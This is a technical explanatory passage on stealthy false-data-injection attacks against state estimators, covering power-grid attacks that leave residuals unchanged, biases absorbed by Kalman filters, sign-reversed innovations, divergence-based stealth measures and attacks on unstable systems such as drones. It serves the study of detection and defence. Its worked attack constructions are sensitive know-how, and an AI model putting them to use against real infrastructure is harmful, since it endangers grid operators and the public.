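The first sum covers only the clean readings. The second covers the process noise ŵ that the trajectory implies, and R² is the variance of the initial state x₀. For any η below one half, Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm's value of L exceeds the ideal one by at most a constant times

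η log(1/η) (m + d(q/r) log log T)

plus a term that vanishes as T grows. Here m is the number of sensors and d the dimension of the state. The excess falls towards zero as corruption becomes rare, and it barely depends on the length of the data, since log log T is only about 2.6 for a million steps.

Simply deleting large readings doesn't work for a system such as a random walk. After 10,000 steps with unit noise, the state is typically about 100 units from its starting point. A fixed threshold therefore has to let readings of that size through, and the attacker can use false readings just as large. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues instead searches for a trajectory together with a label for each reading, clean or corrupted. It requires that:

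- only about a fraction η of the readings are corrupted;
- the trajectory follows the model, with noise of a normal size;
- the clean readings match the trajectory to within normal sensor noise;
- the corrupted readings are spread out enough that the clean ones in each window still contain most of the information about the state.

The algorithm looks for the solution with the smallest L, using its own labels. Trying every combination of labels would take exponential time, so the algorithm instead solves a sum-of-squares relaxation. This is a convex problem that uses averages over a hypothetical distribution of solutions rather than a single choice of labels, and it can be solved in polynomial time. The first pass produces a band that contains the true trajectory with high probability, and the second uses this band to refine the estimate over shorter windows. For real-time use, the algorithm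 removes readings that conflict with the band and runs an ordinary Kalman filter on the rest. The bound is then slightly weaker, with log T in place of log log T.

The method relies on the corrupted steps being random, but an attacker who has taken over a sensor or its connection has no reason to choose them randomly. Chen and colleagues show that an attacker who chooses the steps can make the true state impossible to identify. Suppose the attacker can alter 100 of 1,000 readings of a random walk. The attacker simulates a second random walk that splits off from the true one 200 steps before the end, then replaces a random half of the last 200 readings with noisy measurements of the false walk. Both walks obey the model and each accounts for half of those readings, so no algorithm can tell which is real. By the end, the walks are typically about 20 units apart.

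### How well does this fit deception?

Every guarantee about corrupted sensors assumes that taking over one doesn't give the attacker the others. If all the readings pass through one gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway controls every reading. Cryptographic authentication can protect readings on their way to the estimator, but it doesn't help when the sensors measure a false signal. Ten working satellite receivers that pick up the same false broadcast will agree on the same wrong position, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. If only two of three receivers pick up the false signal, a majority vote rejects the correct one.

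Noise also lets an attacker hide a small change to every sensor. Suppose 100 sensors measure the same quantity, each with a noise variance of 1, and the attacker adds 0.3 to every reading. If the estimate is the average of the readings, its standard deviation is 0.1, so the attack shifts it by three standard deviations. Each individual reading shifts by only 0.3 standard deviations. Even if an engineer knew the true value and tested each reading against it, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would raise an alarm for about 6 per cent of the sensors. Comparing the sensors with each other cannot reveal the attack, because the readings are exactly what intact sensors would produce if the true value were 0.3 higher.

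Under the corrupted-sensor model, this is an attack on all 100 sensors, so there is no guarantee, and Mo and Sinopoli's rule would discard every reading. Yet the estimate is off by only 0.3. Counting attacked sensors doesn't distinguish this attack from one that adds a million to every reading, which anyone looking at the data would notice.

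## How can false data pass the consistency checks and still mislead?

An attack like the one that adds 0.3 to all 100 sensor readings also works when the sensors measure different things, as long as the attacker shifts each reading by the amount that a single change in the state would have shifted it. Control engineers call it false data injection when someone replaces or alters measurements on their way to the estimator.

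### Readings that fit another state

The best-known example comes from power grids. Grid operators estimate the voltage angle at each bus, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect, because the difference between the angles at two buses largely determines how much power flows between them. Their meters measure the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving at buses. In the simplest model, the readings depend linearly on the angles:

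z = Hx + e

In the notation of power engineering, z is the list of readings, x the list of angles and e the meters' errors. The matrix H depends on which lines connect which buses and on the lines' electrical properties. This estimator has no memory. It takes each set of readings by itself, which is possible because there are more meters than angles, and fits the angles by weighted least squares:

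x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to more accurate meters. To check the data, the operator computes the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the readings and the values that the estimated angles imply. An alarm goes off if the residual's length exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described an attack that this check cannot detect. The attacker picks a vector c, the error to introduce into each angle, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The proof takes two lines:

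new estimate = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack shifts the estimate by c but leaves the residual unchanged, so it raises an alarm only if the unaltered readings would have raised one. The proof holds for c of any size, and lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help detect the attack.

Suppose one meter measures the angle at bus 1, another the angle at bus 2, and a third the difference between them. They read 10, 4 and 6.3 degrees, so the third reading is 0.3 degrees higher than the first two imply. Least squares with equal weights spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three meters.

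| Readings altered | Readings | Estimated angles | Size of each residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 4, 6.3 | 10.1 and 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Meter 1 | 13, 4, 6.3 | 12.1 and 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Meters 1 and 3 | 13, 4, 9.3 | 13.1 and 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Meters 1 and 2 | 13, 7, 6.3 | 13.1 and 6.9 | 0.1 |

Changing only meter 1's reading makes the residuals nine times larger. They are all the same size, so the operator knows that something is wrong but not which reading is false. If the attacker also adds 3 to the difference meter's reading, the residuals return to their old values and the estimate for bus 1 is off by the full 3 degrees.

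With m meters and n angles, the readings can disagree in only m − n independent ways. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer article with the same title, prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an undetectable attack, whichever meters they are. In the example, m − n is 1, so controlling any two meters is enough.

An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer of them in a real grid. Each bus connects to only a few others, so most entries of H are zero and a change in one angle affects only the meters nearby. The 2011 article reports simulations on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, the largest of which has 1,122 meters.

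| Goal on the 300-bus grid | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Any error in any angle | 4 |
| A chosen error in one chosen angle | 10 in most cases, 27 at most |
| The same, with all other angles unchanged | Fewer than 40 |
| Chosen errors in ten angles, with all others unchanged | 55 to 140 |

Four meters were also enough to introduce an arbitrary error on the four smaller grids. An ordinary computer found the four-meter attack on the 300-bus grid in about a tenth of a second. Attackers limited to a random selection of meters typically needed 30 to 70 per cent of all the meters for a reasonable chance of success.

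False data can also pass if it changes the residual slightly, because the threshold must leave some slack for ordinary meter errors. In the small example, adding 0.9 to meter 1 alone would move the estimate for bus 1 by 0.6 degrees and each residual by only 0.3. Liu, Ning and Reiter show that an attacker who controls too few meters for an exact attack can still use this slack, although the maximum error in the estimate is then proportional to the slack.

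These results assume a well-informed attacker. H changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also recognise that an estimate makes no sense, even if no alarm has gone off. For these reasons, the 2011 article concludes that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

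The linear model is a further limitation. Power flows actually depend on the angles and voltages through a nonlinear function, z = h(x) + e, and *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) points out that operators' software typically uses a nonlinear model too. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tried both versions on a simulated 14-bus grid. With a linear estimator, adding Hc changed the residual by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is just rounding error. Against a nonlinear estimator, the same attack is generally detectable. But an attacker who knows h can choose a false state x* and add

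a = h(x*) − h(x)

The readings become h(x*) + e, exactly what the meters would have reported, with the same errors, if the grid had been in state x*. Nonlinearity therefore doesn't remove the weakness, but it makes the attack harder. The attacker also has to know the grid's current state, because h(x*) − h(x) depends on it, unlike Hc.

### A bias that the filter absorbs

A Kalman filter's predictions soon include most of a constant bias, such as that of the sensor that always reads 3 units too high, even though the filter uses earlier readings.

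The lane-keeping example, with a = 0.9 and c = 1, shows how far this goes. Suppose the attacker adds a constant b to every reading, and let d be the resulting shift in the estimate. The next prediction shifts by ad, so the innovation shifts by b − ad, and the update adds K times that:

new d = ad + K(b − ad)

Once the filter settles, the new d equals the old one. Solving for d gives

shift in the estimate = Kb / (1 − a + aK)

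shift in the mean innovation = (1 − a)b / (1 − a + aK)

With K = 0.597 and a bias of 2, the estimate shifts by 1.87, which is 2.4 times the standard deviation of 0.773 that the filter calculates for its own error. The mean innovation shifts by 0.31, only 0.2 times its standard deviation of 1.576. The next table shows the attack from its first reading onward. The last column gives the chance of an alarm from a chi-squared test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

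| False reading | Shift in the mean innovation | Shift in the estimate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 1.19 | 25% |
| Second | 0.92 | 1.63 | 9% |
| Third | 0.54 | 1.78 | 6% |
| Fifth | 0.34 | 1.86 | 5.5% |
| In the long run | 0.31 | 1.87 | 5.5% |

The test catches the attack at the first reading only one time in four, and afterwards the alarm rate is almost normal. A test that averages the innovations would need a window of about 230 steps for the shift to reach three standard deviations of the average.

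*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) derives the same pattern for systems with any number of states and sensors. It also proves that no other stable filter of this type makes the worst bias easier to detect at the first reading than the Kalman filter does, because the Kalman filter has the smallest innovation variance. The Kalman filter's weakness appears later, when its estimates follow the biased readings.

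The value of a determines how much of the bias remains visible. With a = 0.5, a bias of 2 would shift the mean innovation by 0.9 standard deviations, and a chi-squared test would raise noticeably more alarms. With a = 0.99 the shift is 0.02 standard deviations, and with a = 1 it is zero.

This happens because the biased readings are what an accurate sensor would report about a vehicle 2 units further to one side. In the model, a vehicle drifts a tenth of the way back to the centre at each step. To stay 2 units further out, this imaginary vehicle would need an extra push of 0.2 per step, which is small compared with the random disturbances, whose standard deviation is 1. When a = 1, there is no drift, so no push is needed and the bias matches another state exactly, as Hc does in the power grid.

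The attacker can also avoid revealing the attack in the first reading. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012), the attacker passes the bias through a low-pass filter, so it approaches its final value gradually. Dong and Teixeira describe a simple version in which the bias moves a fixed fraction of the remaining way to that value at each step. If that fraction is a tenth in the lane-keeping example, the mean innovation shifts by at most 0.31, and the alarm rate never exceeds 5.5 per cent. After 23 readings, the estimate has made 90 per cent of its final shift.

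Gradual attacks also work on power grids when the operator adds a test that uses past estimates. Hoque and colleagues predicted each estimated angle from its recent trend and ran a cumulative-sum test on the prediction errors. This catches a sudden change that the residual test would miss. But if the false angle moves slowly enough, the trend adapts to it and the prediction errors return to normal. On a 118-bus grid, with a false alarm target of 5 per cent, the test detected only 14 per cent of attacks that moved the angle by 0.02 degrees per step.

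The false readings do the most damage when their errors all have the same sign. *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation* (2017) analyses the extra error from any sequence of biases, including random ones with zero mean. Suppose the attacker in the lane-keeping example tossed a coin at each step and added either 2 or −2. The extra mean squared error would be 1.64, less than half the 3.51 that a constant bias of 2 causes. The attack would also be much easier to detect, because the average chi-squared statistic, normally 1, would rise to 3.1, compared with 1.04 for the constant bias.

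### Reversing the innovations

A constant bias leaves a small trace whenever a is below 1. Another attack leaves no trace, but it depends on how the sensor communicates with the estimator.

Some sensors have enough computing power to run their own Kalman filter, and they send the innovation instead of the raw reading. The remote estimator makes the same prediction as the sensor and updates it with the innovation it receives. Wu, Guo and colleagues give two reasons for this design in *Optimal Innovation-Based Deception Attack on Remote State Estimation*. It reduces the remote estimator's workload, and it makes false data easier to detect because genuine innovations are independent and all have the same known distribution.

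Guo, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Linear Cyber-Attack on Remote State Estimation*, consider an attacker who can read and replace every innovation on its way to the estimator. In one dimension, the attacker replaces the innovation e with

false innovation = Te + n

where T is a number and n is random noise, independent of e, with zero mean. To keep the distribution the same, the false innovation must have the normal variance S, so T²S plus the variance of n must equal S. This restricts T to values between −1 and 1. Guo and colleagues prove that the worst choice for the estimator is T = −1 with no noise. The attacker simply reverses the sign of every innovation.

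The reason becomes clear from the effect of a single update. Before it, the remote estimator's prediction has some error. The update subtracts K times the received innovation from that error, so

variance after = variance before + K²S − 2K × covariance

where the covariance is between the prediction error and the received innovation. With c = 1, an honest innovation is the sensor's prediction error plus measurement noise, so its covariance with the prediction error is P. For the false innovation, the covariance is TP. Since KS = P, the formula simplifies to

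variance after = variance before + K²S(1 − 2T)

In the lane-keeping example, K²S is 0.886. Between updates, the variance is multiplied by 0.81 and then increases by 1, as usual. The table shows the value it settles at.

| What the estimator receives | Change in variance at each update | Long-run error variance |
|---|---|---|
| True innovations (T = 1) | −0.89 | 0.597 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5.263 |
| Random numbers with the same distribution (T = 0) | +0.89 | 9.93 |
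| Innovations with the sign reversed (T = −1) | +2.66 | 19.26 |

An unaltered innovation removes some of the error, and a reversed one adds three times that amount. The resulting variance is 32 times the normal value and more than three times what it would be with no sensor. But reversing an innovation doesn't change its size, and because a zero-mean Gaussian distribution is symmetric, the reversed innovations have exactly the same distribution as unaltered ones. They are also still independent of one another, so they would pass a whiteness test.

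With these numbers, every correction is the right size but in the opposite direction, so the remote estimate gradually becomes a mirror image of the correct one. When the vehicle is 2 units right of the centre, the estimator typically places it about 2 units left.

Wu and colleagues simulated a similar system with a = 0.8. They blocked the communication channel for 20 steps, let the estimator recover, and then reversed the innovations for another 20 steps. Reversing the innovations caused much larger errors than blocking the channel. They also proved that an attacker can't do more damage by replacing each innovation with a nonlinear function of it. The received innovation must keep its variance, and no correlation can be below −1, so its covariance with the prediction error can't fall below −P.

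Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, let the attacker combine the current innovation with previous false ones. If the false data must be statistically identical to genuine data, the best attack of this kind is still to reverse the current innovation's sign. In the example, their formula gives an error variance of 16.60 before each update, compared with the normal 1.484.

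All these results assume that the sensor transmits innovations. Liu, Ni and colleagues point out that a raw reading contains the same information, since it is the innovation plus the prediction. But to have the same effect on an estimator that receives raw readings, the attacker would have to send a reading on the wrong side of the estimator's current prediction. The attack has already distorted that prediction, so the attacker would have to run a copy of the deceived filter to calculate it.

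The design also affects recovery. When the attack stops, genuine innovations correct the sensor's prediction, which the remote estimator no longer shares, so the gap between the two estimates shrinks only because a is less than 1. In the example, the gap takes 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its size. With raw readings it would take three, because each reading would pull the estimate back towards the truth. In an unstable system, where a is greater than 1, the gap would keep growing after the attack ended.

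The reversal is harder to hide when there are several sensors. In *Worst-case Analysis of Innovation-based Linear Attack on Remote State Estimation*, Guo, Shi and colleagues study a system in which the remote estimator broadcasts its prediction and each sensor subtracts it from its reading to get the innovation. The attacker must falsify this broadcast too, or the sensors will reveal that the prediction has gone wrong. The innovations are also correlated, because they all contain the same prediction error. Reversing just one would change those correlations, which a chi-squared test that uses all the sensors together could detect.

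An attacker who controls one sensor can avoid this by reading the other innovations and reversing only the part of its own that can't be predicted from them. Suppose two sensors like the ones in the lane-keeping example report innovations of 1.5 and 2, and the attacker controls the first. Given the 2, the expected value of the first is 1.13. The attacker replaces the 1.5, which is 0.37 above that value, with about 0.75, which is the same distance below it. Guo and colleagues prove that this attack does the most damage when the attacker picks the most accurate sensor.

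### What the checks test

A filter relies on a particular relationship between the readings and the state. Consistency checks can test only the distribution of the readings. Many different relationships produce the same distribution, so an attacker can replace one with another without failing the checks.

The attacks differ in how much of the distribution they preserve. Adding Hc to a grid's readings preserves the residuals but changes the estimated angles, so an operator who remembers the previous estimate might still find a large, sudden shift odd. An absorbed bias slightly shifts the mean innovation. Reversing the sign of the innovations leaves the distribution of the received data unchanged, but changes their covariance with the prediction error from 1.484 to −1.484, and no one can calculate that covariance without knowing the true state.

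For the same reason, robust filters that judge a reading by the size of its innovation don't help. The weighted filter of Duran-Martin and colleagues computes its weight from the squared innovation, so an innovation with its sign reversed keeps its weight and moves the estimate just as far in the opposite direction. The gain and the computed error variance depend on the innovation only through this weight, so they don't change. If the sensor and the remote estimator both run this filter, the attack changes none of the weights. A version that rejects large innovations would accept and reject the same ones as it would without the attack.

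## How is stealth measured, and how much damage does it allow?

An attack that passes one check may fail another. Suppose an operator checks only whether the average squared innovation equals its normal value, which is 2.484 in the lane-keeping example. An attacker could then make every innovation 1.576, the square root of that number. This would raise the variance of the filter's prediction error from 1.484 to 77. Bai and Gupta's *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor* shows that no attacker without information about the state can do more damage while passing such a check. But constant innovations look nothing like noise, and a test that averages them without squaring would detect the attack within about ten steps. A limit on the damage from stealthy attacks therefore means little unless the definition of stealth covers every test the operator could run.

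### Stealth against every test

A detector is any rule that takes all the readings so far and decides whether to raise an alarm. Let pF be the probability of a false alarm when there is no attack, and pD the probability of an alarm when there is one. A detector that always raises an alarm has pD = 1 but also pF = 1. One that ignores the readings and guesses at random has pD = pF.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) uses these probabilities to define two levels of stealth. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector has pD greater than pF, so no detector does better than random guessing. This requires the attacked readings to have exactly the same distribution as normal ones.

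The weaker level allows for slow detection. As readings accumulate, a good detector can keep its chance of missing the attack below some fixed limit while making false alarms ever rarer. An attack is ε-stealthy if no such detector can make false alarms fall at an exponential rate faster than ε. Over a large number of steps k, this means

−(1/k) log pF ≤ ε

The Chernoff-Stein lemma, a standard result in information theory, connects this rate to Kullback-Leibler divergence. Every ε-stealthy attack satisfies

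(1/k) D(attacked readings ‖ normal readings) ≤ ε

in the long run. The converse also holds if the attacked readings are ergodic, meaning that their long-run averages are the same in every run.

The constant bias of 2 in the lane-keeping example shifts the mean innovation by 0.31, which gives a divergence of 0.31²/(2 × 2.484), or about 0.02 per step. In the long run, the lowest achievable false alarm probability therefore falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 steps.

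Bai and colleagues also split the divergence into two parts. Converting readings into innovations loses no information, so the divergence between innovations is the same as between readings. Normal innovations are independent of each other, which gives

(1/k) D = average over the k steps of [ I(past; current) + D(current ‖ normal) ]

The first term is the mutual information between the current innovation and all previous ones, which measures how much memory the sequence has. The second compares the current innovation's distribution with its attack-free distribution. A whiteness test checks for the first kind of deviation and a chi-squared test for the second, and the formula puts both on the same scale. Suppose an attacker leaves the distribution of each innovation unchanged but gives successive innovations a correlation of 0.2. If the sequence is Gaussian and each innovation depends only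 on the one before, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − 0.2²), which is also about 0.02 per step. This attack is as detectable as the constant bias, although a chi-squared test on single readings would miss it.

However, ε measures only how fast the false alarm rate can fall. Fang, Qi and colleagues object in *Stealthy Actuator Signal Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* that real detectors usually hold this rate constant, so stealth should be measured by how quickly the chance of missing the attack falls. That speed depends on the divergence in the other direction, D(normal ‖ attacked).

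Fang and colleagues compare two attacks on a system whose innovations normally have a variance of 0.621. The first shifts the mean by 0.6, and the second raises the variance to 1.5483. Both have the same ε, just under 0.3, but with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best possible detector catches the first attack sooner. This is because the reverse divergence is about 0.29 per step for the shifted mean and 0.16 for the larger variance. They therefore define (ε, δ)-stealthiness, which limits the divergence in both directions.

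### How much error a given ε allows

The attacker in Bai and colleagues' paper replaces the commands sent to the system, such as steering commands, and leaves the sensors alone. The filter still uses the original commands, so its predictions are wrong. With one sensor, the limit on the damage can be derived in three steps.

Suppose an attack multiplies the average squared innovation by d, from S to dS. Of all innovation sequences with this average, independent Gaussian innovations with zero mean are the hardest to detect because they have the smallest divergence from normal operation, ½(d − 1 − log d) per step.

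Second, set this divergence equal to ε to find the largest d that an ε-stealthy attack can reach:

d = 2ε + 1 + log d

This equation has two solutions when ε is positive, and the bound uses the larger one.

Third, convert d into an estimation error. The sensor still measures the true state, so an innovation is c times the prediction error plus fresh sensor noise, and its average square is c² times the mean squared prediction error plus r. Subtracting the noise gives

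mean squared prediction error ≤ P + (d − 1)S/c²

With several sensors, ε is replaced by e, which is ε divided by the number of sensors, so d = 2e + 1 + log d. The bound then applies to a weighted sum of squared errors, which can rise by at most d − 1 for each sensor. The table gives results for one sensor, with errors for the lane-keeping example. Its last column is the reverse divergence, which applies to detectors with a fixed false alarm rate.

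| ε per step | d | Largest prediction-error variance | Reverse divergence per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.48 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 2.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 3.40 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 10.19 | 0.36 |

When ε is small, the damage grows like its square root. Write d = 1 + x, where x is the extra variance as a share of S. For small x, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, so the equation becomes 2ε ≈ x²/2, or

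x ≈ 2√ε

The divergence is smallest at x = 0 and barely changes near that minimum, so a small increase in variance reduces the attacker's stealth very little. For large ε, the logarithm has little effect, and the damage grows almost in proportion to ε.

Because the extra squared error per step scales with the square root of ε, a stealthier attack can do more total damage before it is detected. If an attacker reduces ε from 0.01 to 0.0001, the extra squared error per step falls by about nine tenths. But detection takes roughly a hundred times as long, so the total extra squared error before detection is about ten times larger.

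Bai and colleagues construct an attack that reaches the bound. In the lane-keeping example with ε = 0.01, the attacker draws a random number n with variance 0.53 at each step and adds it to the steering command. The filter's next prediction doesn't include this change, so it is off by n. The update removes 60 per cent of the error and the vehicle's dynamics shrink the rest slightly, which leaves an error of 0.36n in the following prediction. This error would make successive innovations correlated, so the attacker also subtracts 0.36n from the next command, which keeps the innovations independent and changes only their variance.

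The attacker needs to know only the model and the original commands. Seeing the state or the readings would not increase the maximum damage. The construction works if the system is right-invertible, which means that for any pattern of readings, there is a sequence of commands that produces it. This requires at least as many command channels as sensors. For other systems, Bai and colleagues offer an approximate attack, whose damage fell somewhat short of the bound in a simulation with two command channels and three sensors.

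### Can a strictly stealthy attack do harm?

The first row of the table implies that a strictly stealthy attacker can't increase the estimation error, and Bai and colleagues state this as a corollary. But reversing the sign of every innovation is strictly stealthy, and it raises the prediction-error variance in the same example to 16.60.

Both results are correct because they concern different attackers. The third step of the derivation assumes that sensor noise is independent of the prediction error. This is true when an attacker changes only the commands, since the sensor then measures the altered state with fresh noise. So if the innovations still have a variance of 2.484, subtracting the noise variance of 1 gives a prediction-error variance of 1.484.

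If an attacker alters readings already taken, the received innovations may no longer equal the prediction error plus independent noise. Their variance is still 2.484, but their size then gives no information about the error.

Bai and Gupta study this second kind of attacker and give two strictly stealthy examples. In the first, the attacker simulates a fictitious system with the same dynamics and noise statistics as the real one, and replaces the real readings with simulated ones. The attacker needs no information about the real state. The estimator tracks the fictitious system correctly, and in the lane-keeping example the variance of the estimator's prediction error for the real vehicle is 9.04.

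The second example reverses the sign of every raw reading. If the filter's initial estimate is zero and there are no commands, this also reverses all its innovations and estimates, so the attacker needn't run a copy of the filter. The error variance becomes P plus four times the variance of the predicted state, which is again 16.60. The harm that a given level of stealth allows therefore depends on what the attacker controls, and the bound for altered commands does not limit the harm from altered readings.

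### A limit for all time

An ε-stealthy attack eventually becomes detectable if ε is positive, because the total divergence can keep growing. That may be good enough for an attacker who needs a fixed amount of time. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, use a stronger definition that doesn't weaken with time. They require that, at any time after the attack starts, no detector's pD exceeds its pF by more than a fixed amount. They also call this amount ε, but it is written g here because it is a difference between probabilities, not a rate.

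The largest possible difference between pD and pF is the total variation distance between the two distributions of readings. This distance is at most √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the total divergence since the attack began. An attack therefore meets the definition if, however long it lasts,

total divergence ≤ log(1/(1 − g²))

When g = 0.1, the best detector does at most ten percentage points better than guessing, and the limit is about 0.01. An attack with ε = 0.01 under the earlier definition would reach this limit in a single step. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) expresses the same condition as a requirement that the sum of the false alarm and missed detection probabilities never fall below 1 − g.

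This limit severely restricts an attacker who adds a preset sequence of offsets to the readings of a stable system. With Gaussian noise, such an attack can shift the estimate by at most √(2DV), where D is the total divergence and V is the variance of the estimate across repeated runs. In the lane-keeping example, V is 4.67, so a total divergence of 0.01 allows a shift of 0.31, less than half the filter's normal standard error of 0.77. The constant bias of 2 fails the test because it adds 0.02 to the divergence at every step.

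If a were 1 instead of 0.9, the state would be a random walk and V would grow with time. The same total divergence would then allow a shift of about 10 after 5,000 steps. (Replaced readings are a different matter: reversed innovations have zero divergence, so they satisfy this definition too.)

### Why unstable systems are worse

In an unstable system, a small deviation grows by itself unless a controller corrects it. An inverted pendulum is the standard example. Some systems are unstable by design, including aircraft, which can then change altitude more easily. For a linear system of this kind, Khazraei and Pajic describe a sensor attack that needs only two rules:

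new s = As

false reading = true reading − Cs

The attacker starts with a tiny s in a direction in which the system is unstable, so s grows exponentially. The false readings describe an imaginary system whose state is the real state minus s. The controller responds to these readings and keeps the imaginary system stable. But both systems receive the same commands and disturbances, which cancel out of the difference between them, so s keeps growing as if there were no controller.

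The imaginary system is a normally controlled system that started from a slightly different state. A stable controller soon removes the effect of that difference, so the total divergence stays below a constant times the square of the initial s. The attacker can choose s small enough to keep the total divergence as low as desired and still drive the real state arbitrarily far away; a smaller s only makes the attack take longer.

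If a = 1.1, an s of 0.01 grows to 10 in 73 steps. Starting from 0.001 increases this to 97 steps but makes the limit on the divergence a hundred times lower. The relationship between stealth and damage is thus quite different from the square-root law, which sets a maximum error for each ε. Bai and colleagues' bound also applies to unstable systems, but only because their attacker does not tamper with the sensors, so unaltered readings keep correcting the estimate.

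In a linear system, the attacker only needs to control the sensors that register the chosen unstable direction, because the other sensors' readings don't have to change. Khazraei and Pajic prove that the operator's estimate converges to what it would have been without the attack, so the operator gets no warning from it.

Their nonlinear simulations include a drone hovering at a height of 10 metres. The attack moved it 20 metres sideways in 50 seconds, and the initial s determined the direction.

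In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) extend the idea to vehicles that steer by camera. The attacker must supply false images that match the imaginary state, rather than add a conspicuous patch to the real ones. They find that a system is more vulnerable if it diverges faster without control, or if its controller normally settles faster. A fast controller, which engineers usually want, makes the attack harder to detect because it removes the initial mismatch sooner.

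### Designing the best attack

So far, stealth has been a fixed limit. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, instead let the attacker trade it against damage. They consider a system that runs in continuous time for a fixed period. The operator sees only noisy readings, suspects nothing, and steers towards a target while trying not to use too much control effort. The attacker can push the state and add an offset τ to the readings, and chooses both to minimise

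detectability − λ × damage + cost of pushing

Damage is the operator's expected cost, which combines distance from the target with control effort. The weight λ reflects how much the attacker values damage.

To measure detectability, Zhou and Hu take the logarithm of how much more probable the observed innovations are under the attack than without it, and average this over runs with the attack. This average is the total Kullback-Leibler divergence over the period. With one sensor of noise intensity σ², it equals

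½ ∫ E[(cΔ + τ)²] / σ² dt

where Δ is the difference between the estimate of an observer who knows about the attack and the operator's estimate. The quantity cΔ + τ is the error that the attack adds to the innovations.

An attacker can make this quantity zero by pushing a vehicle to one side and subtracting the resulting displacement from the readings. The vehicle is then in the wrong place, but the innovations are unchanged. The objective must therefore penalize pushing, because otherwise the attacker could push the vehicle without limit and the problem would have no solution.

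In this model, sensor offsets alone always leave some trace, but some pushes on the state alone leave none because the sensors don't register them. Zhou and Hu conclude that attacks on the state are inherently stealthier than attacks on the readings. However, their model doesn't cover attacks that reverse the innovations, because it lets the attacker add an offset but not change the sensor noise. A trace can also be extremely small, as with a slowly growing bias in a random walk.

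The chi-squared test is poor at detecting a steady offset because it adds up squared changes in the innovations over short intervals. As the intervals get shorter, random noise dominates these squares and the offset's contribution vanishes. A likelihood test keeps the sign and timing of each change, so it doesn't lose the information about the offset.

Zhou and Hu derive the best attack for two kinds of attacker. The first fixes the whole attack in advance, which leads to differential equations that a computer can solve directly. The second adapts the pushes to the readings as they arrive, but still fixes the sensor offsets in advance. If the offsets also depended on the readings, the attacker would be changing the data used to choose them, and the standard method of separating estimation from control would fail. Zhou and Hu therefore find the best pushes for any given offsets, then choose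 the offsets.

In simulations of a state that drifts back towards zero, the attacks visibly displaced the true state but hardly changed the operator's estimate. Putting more weight on damage made the attacks larger and orders of magnitude more detectable, although their detectability remained very low. Both the fixed and adaptive attacks did more damage than random noise or a sine wave and were harder to detect, and the adaptive attack did the most damage.

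In a further simulation, the defender learned everything about each attack after it happened and adjusted the controller. The attacker then designed a new attack, and the process repeated. The attacks grew larger in every round, and the operator's cost rose with them. This is weak evidence about real contests because the defender prepared only for the previous attack.

The measure of detectability, by contrast, favours the defender, because it assumes a test designed with knowledge of what the attack looks like. A real defender would have to estimate the attack from the same data, and Zhou and Hu leave simulations against a detector that does this to future work. They also prove that their equations have a solution only over a limited period, which can shorten as λ increases.

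### Does the attacker know the model?

Nearly all these results assume that the attacker knows the system's dynamics, and many also require the attacker to know the noise statistics. Fang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a sophisticated attacker can derive the model from physical principles or estimate it from data. Their argument is more plausible for a standard commercial drone than for a power grid, whose model keeps changing.

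The assumption that the attacker knows everything matters less for upper bounds on damage, because a bound that holds for such an attacker also holds for one who knows less. But a proof that a system is vulnerable depends on the attacker having the knowledge the attack requires.

How much the attacker must know depends on the system. The attack on unstable linear systems uses only the matrices A and C, so the attacker needn't know the controller, the filter's gain, the noise statistics or the current state. For a general nonlinear system, the attacker also needs the state and the commands, or good estimates of them. If the attacker uses estimates, Khazraei and Pajic's limit on the divergence includes a term for the estimation error that accumulates at every step, so the guarantee no longer holds for all time.

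A wrong model can also limit an otherwise unlimited attack. Suppose the true value of a is 1.1 but the attacker uses 1.08. The imaginary system appears to receive an unexplained push of 0.02s at each step. With a process noise variance of 1, the push adds at most (0.02s)²/2 to the divergence per step. This is 0.02 when the real state is 10 units away and 2 when it is 100 units away, so the attack becomes easier to detect as the damage grows.

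Khazraei and Pajic observed this in simulations of a pole balancing on a cart. They designed an attack with a linear model, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. By the time the pole had tilted 23 degrees, a cumulative-sum test was raising alarms at almost ten times its normal rate. In another simulation, an attacker who knew the nonlinear model but estimated the state poorly was also easier to detect than one with accurate estimates.

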